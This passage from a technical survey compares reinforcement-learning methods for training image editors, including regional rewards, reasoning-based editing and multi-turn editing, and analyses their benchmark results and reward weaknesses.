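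*Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing*, by Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), changes how the editor makes its attempts. Suppose one attempt scores 0.8 for the car and 0.2 for the street, while another scores 0.4 and 0.7. The second has the higher total, so training favors it despite its worse car, because its street happened to turn out better. If both streets scored 0.5, training would favor the first attempt.

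The method, RC-GRPO-Editing, makes the streets more alike by changing the starting noise mainly inside a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the edit. It begins with one noise image ε* and mixes in new noise δ for each attempt:

starting noise = √(1 − α²)·ε* + α·δ

The coefficient α is large inside the mask and close to zero outside it, so all attempts start with nearly the same noise for the street but different noise for the car. The editor then uses its ordinary deterministic sampler.

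That sampler provides no step probabilities, so the method uses a substitute from Neighbor GRPO. The updated editor starts again from the noise that produced one earlier attempt, and the algorithm measures how close its path comes to each attempt in the group. Training moves the path towards attempts with high advantages. Ouyang and colleagues scale the distances for the car and the street separately, because the much larger street would otherwise dominate.

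EditScore provides the main reward, but they also reward the editor for directing its attention to the car. While the editor generates an image, its attention weights determine how strongly each part of the picture interacts with the words of the instruction. The extra reward is the average attention per image token inside the mask, divided by the average over the whole picture. If the car covers 5% of the picture and receives 20% of the attention, the extra reward is 4.

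The table shows results for FLUX.1 Kontext on 2,465 CompBench requests to add, remove or replace an object. The first two measures compare the edited object with a reference image and with a written description. PSNR measures how closely the background pixels match the source, and LPIPS measures perceptual difference, so lower is better.

| Training | Match with reference | Match with description | Background PSNR | Background LPIPS |
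|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 21.03 | 24.59 | 0.071 |
| GRPO with noise varied everywhere | 0.823 | 21.56 | 24.38 | 0.075 |
| The same, plus attention reward | 0.823 | 21.55 | 24.88 | 0.064 |
| Noise varied mainly inside the mask | 0.827 | 21.57 | 24.95 | 0.060 |
| The same, plus attention reward | 0.830 | 21.59 | 25.53 | 0.052 |

Ordinary GRPO produced almost all of the improvement in how well the edited images matched the description, but it slightly damaged the background. The regional noise and attention reward reversed that damage without weakening the edits. Compared with the untrained editor, the full method reduced the squared error in the background by about a fifth.

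Qwen-Image-Edit also improved on both measures. Its match with the description rose from 21.33 to 21.52, and its PSNR rose from 24.39 to 25.39. On GEdit-Bench, however, Kontext's overall score rose by only 0.07 points, with semantic consistency almost unchanged, while Qwen-Image-Edit's rose by 0.18.

In a human study of 800 trials, participants chose the best of several editors' outputs. They chose the trained Qwen editor 184 times, compared with 102 for the original, and the trained Kontext editor 159 times, compared with 120 for the original. They didn't rate instruction following and preservation separately.

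### Separate advantages for the car and the street

*Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by region instead. A language model uses the instruction to identify the object to edit, and the segmentation model SAM3 outlines that object in both the source and the edited image. The mask is the union of the two outlined areas, so it also works when the editor adds, removes or moves an object.

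The car's reward comes mainly from a vision-language model's score for how well the edit follows the instruction. The street's reward combines three measures of how closely the pixels and structures outside the mask match the source. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each reward and applies it only to the image tokens in the corresponding region.

The four attempts used earlier to show how an equal-weight reward encourages copying now get different advantages, though their invented instruction-following and preservation scores are unchanged.

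| Attempt | One advantage for the whole picture | Advantage for the car | Advantage for the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 1.34 | −1.67 | 1.70 |
| Red car, altered street | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Pale red car, badly altered street | −1.34 | 0.19 | −0.57 |
| Well-painted car, unrecognizable street | −0.45 | 0.93 | −0.85 |

The copy now serves as a good example for the street but a bad one for the car. Training encourages the last attempt's paintwork and discourages its changes to the surroundings. The separation is incomplete because both regions depend on the same network weights, so an update that preserves the street can still make the editor less likely to edit the car.

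The table shows GEdit-Bench results for FLUX.1 Kontext after Xu and colleagues trained it with different rewards. A pixel counts as unchanged if its red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255, differ from the source by less than 20 in total.

| Training | Unchanged pixels outside the mask | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 6.58 | 7.43 | 6.04 |
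| UniWorld's Edit-R1 | 52.0% | 7.32 | 7.54 | 6.84 |
| Instruction-following reward only | 52.5% | 7.02 | 7.29 | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 5.42 | 7.76 | 5.09 |
| Both rewards added together | 57.9% | 6.63 | 7.54 | 6.15 |
| Separate advantages (Edit-GRPO) | 60.3% | 6.81 | 7.56 | 6.34 |

The Edit-R1 result helps explain the large gains in *UniWorld-V2*. Semantic consistency rose even though more of the background changed, so the improvement probably came from following instructions better. The same pattern appears in Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, where the share of unchanged pixels fell from 56.7% to 51.0% after Edit-R1 training.

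Training only for preservation produced the highest share of unchanged pixels but a much worse editor, so judging PreserveReward's editor by preservation alone can mislead. On every measure in the table, keeping the two advantages separate worked better than adding the rewards together.

Edit-GRPO still involves a trade-off for Kontext, where it raised semantic consistency by 0.23, compared with 0.74 for Edit-R1. For Qwen, Edit-GRPO raised the share of unchanged pixels to 63.0% and semantic consistency from 8.23 to 8.40, slightly above Edit-R1's 8.34. On ImgEdit-Bench, Edit-R1 scored higher overall for both editors, while Edit-GRPO preserved more of the background.

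The preservation gains may look larger than they are, because Xu and colleagues used the same method to create masks and similar pixel measures in both training and testing. An editor could learn to score well on these measures without users noticing a comparable improvement. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the editor trained only for instruction following and the untrained editor, since neither used the preservation reward.

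### Keeping some of the whole-picture score

SpatialFlow-GRPO extends regional credit to requests with several edits. If the instruction is "make the car red and put a dog by the door", SFReward scores the car, the dog and the background separately. The algorithm compares each car with the cars in the other attempts and each dog with the other dogs. It then combines every regional advantage with the advantage for the whole picture:

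combined advantage = (1 − α) × whole-picture advantage + α × regional advantage

Here α sets how much the regional score counts, and it rises from a small value to 0.5 in the best version. The algorithm also gives small regions more weight than their area would, so a car that covers 5% of the picture accounts for about 11% of the update.

Yang and colleagues trained OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO and with SpatialFlow-GRPO, a regional method, using the same reward model for both. OmniGen2's GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.42 to 6.99 with Flow-GRPO and to 7.29 with SpatialFlow-GRPO. For FLUX.2-klein-4B, the corresponding scores were 6.58, 6.73 and 6.80. These overall scores don't separate instruction following from preservation.

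Using regional advantages alone produced a gain of 0.50, slightly below the 0.57 from ordinary Flow-GRPO, so whole-picture scores remained useful. They cover qualities such as composition and identity, and regional scores may be noisier because a small error can change a small region's score considerably.

The best result, 7.29, was also chosen from 14 combinations of settings tested on the same benchmark. The area settings on either side of the one used scored only 7.10 and 7.09, which suggests that part of its lead is chance.

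### When the mask is wrong

All these training methods depend on an accurate mask or box. If a mask misses the car's hood, Edit-GRPO treats the hood as part of the street and rewards the editor for leaving it blue. If a mask is so large that it includes the bicycle, changes to the bicycle don't reduce the preservation reward. Boxes are less precise than outlines, since even a perfect box around a car includes some pavement.

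Edit-GRPO's masks also depend on the edited image, so an editor may be able to avoid a penalty by changing the mask. If it draws a larger car that covers the bicycle, the mask grows with the car, and the missing bicycle no longer counts as damage to the street. The instruction-following score might still fall, but only if the vision-language model detects the error.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that bad masks can make training less stable and less effective. In their preservation tests, they discard images where the mask covers less than 1% of the picture, because such a small mask usually means SAM3 failed to find the object. But some real edits are that small, such as changing the lettering on a distant sign, so the tests leave out cases where almost the whole picture should stay the same.

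They also discard images where the mask covers more than 95% of the picture, and exclude all edits to style, text and tone. The preservation results for Edit-GRPO therefore apply only to edits with a region that SAM3 can outline.

### Edits that spread beyond the mask

"Turn this photo into a watercolor" has no unedited region, so a pixel comparison would count every brushstroke as damage.

Shadows and reflections are harder because the main edit does have a clear outline. If the instruction is to remove a car, its shadow should disappear too, but the mask may cover only the car. Edit-GRPO's pixel reward then favors an attempt that removes the car but leaves its shadow. The vision-language model might lower the instruction-following score for the leftover shadow, but the algorithm applies that score only inside the mask. SpatialFlow-GRPO partly avoids this problem because its whole-picture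 advantage still affects the shadow.

RC-GRPO-Editing doesn't directly penalize changed pixels, and the finished editor needs no mask. But its attention reward could discourage the editor from updating a shadow or reflection. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that edits affecting lighting and reflections remain difficult because their method separates the regions only in the starting noise. Still, training with masks didn't prevent either of their editors from improving at wider edits, such as the background and tone changes in GEdit-Bench.

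## Does the training work for edits that need reasoning, many details or several turns?

Reinforcement learning has improved editors not only on simple requests such as "make the car red", but also on requests that require working out the intended result, making several changes at once or building on earlier edits. However, some of the improvement on reasoning comes from having a language model expand the request, and even the best editors still fail most sequences of three edits.

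These requests are also harder to score. If the instruction is "show the ice after an hour in the sun", the reward model has to infer that there should be a puddle before it can check for one. A request to paint the car red, paint the door green and hang two lamps beside the sign has parts that can fail separately. An editor that gets each part right 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right 51% of the time. A single score doesn't show which part failed. In a series of edits, each one starts from the previous output. If the first edit turns the car into a van, a later request to remove the car's roof rack may be impossible.

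### Counting and moving objects

In *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing*, Ahmadi, Awal and colleagues (2025) trained an editor called EARL. It is based on Emu3, an 8-billion-parameter model that turns both text and images into tokens and predicts them one at a time, instead of using flow matching. The model assigns each token a probability, so GRPO works without the random sampler that Flow-GRPO needs.

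The editor first learned from 750,000 simple edits, such as recoloring or adding an object. The reinforcement learning stage added harder edits that change the number of objects, their positions or a person's actions. The editor made eight attempts at each request, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored them on the four VIEScore criteria. The table shows average scores out of 10 from GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks.

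| Edits in supervised fine-tuning | Edits in reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 3.88 |
| Simple | Simple | 4.06 |
| Simple | Hard | 4.30 |
| Simple | Both | 4.57 |
| Simple | Both, with longer training | 4.80 |
| Both | None | 3.32 |
| Both | Both | 4.49 |

Adding hard edits to supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, but adding them to reinforcement learning raised it. Reinforcement learning added 1.17 points to the editor fine-tuned on both simple and hard edits, compared with 0.69 for the one fine-tuned only on simple edits. Ahmadi and colleagues call the larger gain modest, but that editor finished lower only because it had started lower. The best version scored slightly higher than OmniGen (4.70), a diffusion-based editor trained on about five times as much editing data.

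On VisMin, a benchmark of small changes, the counting score rose from 4.22 to 5.72 and the spatial relations score from 2.91 to 4.14. Action edits didn't improve (3.09 before, 2.96 after). Ahmadi and colleagues say this is because the editor was already very poor at actions, which would have left few good attempts to reinforce.

The reward was also unreliable on hard requests. When the instruction was to reduce ten birds to three, two similar results received scores of 0 and 4.5. When the editor had to move a person to the right, the reward did not account for changes in the person's appearance. The grader's correlation with human ratings was also low on a set of kitchen actions, at 0.18 compared with 0.43 across all the edits tested, so it might miss real progress on actions.

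Ahmadi and colleagues also taught a version of the editor to reason in writing before editing, by describing the scene, giving the object's coordinates and predicting the result. This lowered the average score from 3.88 to 3.50, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 3.68. The reasoning was usually plausible, but the images often didn't match it and had more artifacts. The researchers suggest that Emu3 couldn't use its own reasoning well because its pretraining didn't include sequences that alternate between text and images.

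### Training the plan together with the image

*ThinkRL-Edit* reports much better results with written reasoning. It starts from Qwen-Edit and Bagel, editors that each have one part that interprets images and text and another that generates images. The first part writes a plan describing the expected result, and the second makes a group of images from it. The editor then comments on each image and uses its comments to make a new version. For the melting ice, the plan might describe smaller cubes in a puddle, and the editor might comment that the cubes still have sharp edges.

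Training uses the scores of both the first and second versions. It makes the words and denoising steps that led to good images more likely, whereas Flow-GRPO changes only the denoising.

To score instruction following, Gemini writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each source image and instruction. Qwen3-VL answers them for each edited image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Qwen3-VL also scores preservation and visual quality.

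ThinkRL-Edit doesn't combine these scores into a weighted sum before comparing the images. It keeps only images that all the scores rank in the same order, then averages their scores to calculate the advantages. The four attempts at the red car from the earlier examples show the effect, leaving out visual quality:

| Attempt | Instruction following | Preservation | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
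| Copy of the source | 0 | 1 | No |
| Red car, altered street | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Pale red car, badly altered street | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Well-painted car, unrecognizable street | 0.7 | 0.1 | No |

The red car in the altered street beats the pale one on both scores, so training favors it. The copy is worse than every other attempt on one score and better on the other, so it is excluded, and training neither rewards nor penalizes copying. The paper doesn't explain which images the method keeps when several sets would be consistent.

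The next table shows how each part of the method affected Qwen-Edit's scores, out of 100, on the reasoning benchmark KRIS-Bench. All versions except the original one plan and revise their edits when tested.

| Version of Qwen-Edit | Instruction following | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.54 | 76.37 |
| Planning and revision, no training | 59.68 | 75.60 |
| Image generation trained | 60.79 | 74.67 |
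| Interpretation trained as well | 66.82 | 78.58 |
| Planning added to training | 69.29 | 77.81 |
| Revision added to training | 71.16 | 77.52 |

Training only the image generator added about 1 point to instruction following, while also training the part that interprets the request added 6. Better denoising evidently helps little if the editor can't predict what melted ice should look like. Instruction following also depended on the reward, reaching 64.28 with an ordinary 1-to-5 rating and a weighted average. The checklist raised it to 68.04, and replacing the weighted average with the consistent ranking raised it to 71.16.

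In a study where 34 participants each made 24 comparisons of five editors, they chose the trained Qwen editor as the best at following instructions 48% of the time and the original Qwen editor 10% of the time. The difference in visual quality was much smaller, at 24% against 19%. Planning and revision nearly double the time an edit takes.

The result on RISE-Bench, another reasoning benchmark, is less certain. Qwen-Edit's overall score rose from 8.9 to 29.7, but the two figures probably come from test sets of different sizes. The trained editors' scores in all four categories fit multiples of 1/16, which suggests 64 requests in total, while the original model's scores fit a set of 360. If the smaller set was a random sample, the gain would still exceed the margin of error of about 11 points. The paper doesn't mention a smaller set, so readers can't tell how its requests were chosen.

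### Why the two papers disagree about reasoning

EARL and ThinkRL-Edit differ in almost everything that could affect the value of reasoning.

| | EARL | ThinkRL-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Emu3, not pretrained on alternating text and images | Qwen-Edit and Bagel, both stronger at editing before this training |
| Reasoning | Learned from examples, written once before the edit | A plan, then comments on the first result and a new version |
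| Reward | The same four criteria for every request | A separate checklist for each request |
| Tests | Mostly instructions that state the desired change | Instructions whose result often has to be inferred |

The choice of test edits may matter most. A plan adds little to "make the car red", but it can turn "show the ice after an hour in the sun" into an instruction that an image generator can follow. A checklist can also reward that inference directly, while a general question about whether the edit succeeded requires the reward model to infer the result itself.

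Even without reinforcement learning, the measured gain from reasoning can depend heavily on the benchmark. In ThinkRL-Edit's comparison, Bagel's built-in reasoning mode raised the model's overall score on RISE-Bench from 6.1 to 11.9 but left it almost unchanged on KRIS-Bench (48.69 against 48.71).

ThinkRL-Edit's gain doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone, because the second version gives the editor another chance to fix mistakes. The paper also doesn't test an editor that is trained with the same rewards but edits without a plan. EARL compares training with and without written reasoning, but only on an editor that struggled to use the reasoning.

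### Instructions with several details

*CogniEdit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on exact colors, positions and quantities. A vision-language model first rewrites the instruction in more detail. Then, at each layer of the editor, a small added network chooses a position in the instruction and inserts learned vectors there. The vectors are meant to direct attention to words such as "purple" or "five", because the original editor focused on general words such as "change" throughout.

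CogniEdit's reinforcement learning method extends Flow-GRPO, which treats each noisy picture as fixed when it updates a step. CogniEdit instead passes the gradient back from picture to picture across five successive steps, so the update can account for how an early step affects later ones. The gradient doesn't pass through the network's input at each step, a shortcut that helps keep training stable. The method also multiplies the probability ratios of the five steps, so an update that makes each step 3% more likely makes the five together about 16% more likely (1.03⁵).

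Li and colleagues call this dense optimization, but the reward still comes only from the finished image. DenseGRPO, a different method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, estimates the finished image at every step and rewards each step for how much it improves the estimated image.

CogniEdit's reward has two apparent weaknesses. It adds scores of up to 5 each for instruction following, coherence and preservation, so an unchanged copy of the source image can get 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, more than a real edit with 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. The published formula also averages the advantages of all attempts at the same edit. Training on this formula as written would reinforce every attempt at an easy request, including the failures, and discourage every attempt at a hard one. The mistake may be only in the published formula and not in the actual training.

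The table gives average scores on KRIS-Bench. The middle column shows Qwen-Image-Edit with a vision-language model that reasons about the instructions, but without CogniEdit's training.

| Category | Original | With reasoning about instructions | CogniEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 66.40 | 77.99 | 77.64 |
| Natural science | 57.30 | 64.78 | 67.42 |
| Knowledge reasoning | 53.39 | 55.48 | 59.29 |

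Reasoning about the instructions produced most of the improvement in the first two categories. The training helped most with knowledge reasoning, where the full method gained 3.81 points. Without the attention mechanism, however, the dense training lowered the average from 55.48 to 54.66. The editor made more of the requested changes, raising the instruction-following score from 35.03 to 41.73, but it kept less of the rest of the picture intact, and the preservation score fell from 71.33 to 62.67.

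Ten people rated CogniEdit 3.49 out of 5 on average for following instructions, compared with 2.72 for the version that only reasons about instructions. On ordinary requests in GEdit-Bench, CogniEdit scored 7.29, slightly below the original editor's 7.40.

None of these scores isolates instructions with several details. The hybrid requests in ImgEdit-Bench test such instructions more directly. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 made its largest gain on these requests with the UniWorld team's training, which doesn't carry gradients across steps, so it is unclear whether CogniEdit's more complex training is necessary. Li and colleagues compare CogniEdit with ordinary GRPO only in charts of image-text similarity, where CogniEdit improved faster and more steadily.

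### Several edits in a row

*MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an editor on sequences of three instructions. In each attempt, the editor completes the whole sequence, working from its own previous output, so it has to cope with its own mistakes during training as it does in use.

A vision-language model scores instruction following from 1 to 5 for each turn, and the reward is the average. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding a sequence only if all three edits succeeded. That reward matches what users want, but successes can be too rare to learn from. If each edit independently has a 30% chance of success, only 2.7% of sequences succeed. A group of 16 attempts then averages 0.43 successful sequences, so most groups contain none for the editor to learn from. Scores from 1 to 5 worked better because they give credit for partial success.

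The second reward measures how well the background and unchanged objects match. Instruction-following rewards varied much more within a group, with about 5.8 times the variance, so they would dominate a simple sum. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each reward, then combine them:

total advantage = instruction-following advantage + 0.3 × preservation advantage

Every turn and every denoising step in the sequence gets this total. If the first edit leaves the car hard to recognize and the third edit fails as a result, training discourages the first edit as well. But it also discourages a good first edit if a later turn fails for an unrelated reason. Averaging over many sequences should reduce this problem.

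The weight given to preservation again matters. In an experiment that varied it for FLUX.1 Kontext, a weight of 1 raised preservation from 90.85 to 91.72 but lowered instruction following from 56.07 to 50.44. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the editor making only tiny changes or none at all.

The main results come from EdiVal-Bench, which tests three-turn sequences. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which every edit so far had succeeded, and the preservation score after the third edit.

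| Editor | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | Preservation after turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 60.0 | 32.7 | 16.6 | 90.2 |
| With MT-EditFlow | 62.2 | 39.0 | 22.9 | 90.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 67.8 | 45.6 | 28.7 | 87.3 |
| With MT-EditFlow | 70.3 | 48.1 | 31.5 | 89.0 |
| Seedream 4.0 (closed) | 75.9 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 85.9 |

Part of Kontext's improvement comes from a smaller buildup of errors. Before training, its success rate on individual edits fell from 60.0% in the first turn to 51.4% in the third. After training, it fell only from 62.2% to 61.2%. Multiplying the success rates of the three turns gives about 17% before training and 24% after, close to the measured results. By this estimate, about two thirds of the gain comes from the smaller decline and one third from better editing in general.

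FLUX.2 had less of this problem, with a decline of 2.3 points before training and 0.4 after. Training on single edits also improved results after three turns, though Huang and colleagues got the best results by training on longer sequences. They didn't test sequences of more than three edits.

### When each edit looks consistent but the face drifts

A sequence of edits can keep each image close to the previous one and still end far from the original. Suppose a woman stands beside a car, and the user asks the editor, over three turns, to make the car red, put a dog by the door and remove the bicycle. Her face should stay the same throughout.

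One way to measure similarity is to turn each face into a vector and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose each of three edits rotates the vector by 15 degrees in the same direction. Successive faces then have a similarity of 0.97, but the final face is 45 degrees from the original. In another sequence, the vector rotates by 20 degrees, returns to the original, then rotates by 20 degrees again.

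| Face and comparison | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting face, compared with the previous image | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Drifting face, compared with the original | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Changing and returning face, compared with the previous image | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Changing and returning face, compared with the original | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

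A reward that compares each result with the previous image scores the drifting face higher, even though the woman ends up less recognizable. Comparing each result with the original image instead reverses the ranking.

In its main text, *MT-EditFlow* describes a preservation reward that compares the edited image with the original. It argues that comparing successive images isn't meaningful, because the earlier one may already have changed too much. But according to the appendix, the reward used in training does compare successive images. If so, it can't reliably prevent gradual drift from the original.

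The instruction-following reward offers some protection. Its vision-language model receives the original and all three edited images and is prompted to check for unintended changes. It could detect that the woman looks different, although such models often miss small changes to a face. The preservation scores also rose slightly for both editors, so they show no sign that training made drift worse. But they average the background and all unchanged objects, so a changed face may have little effect on them.
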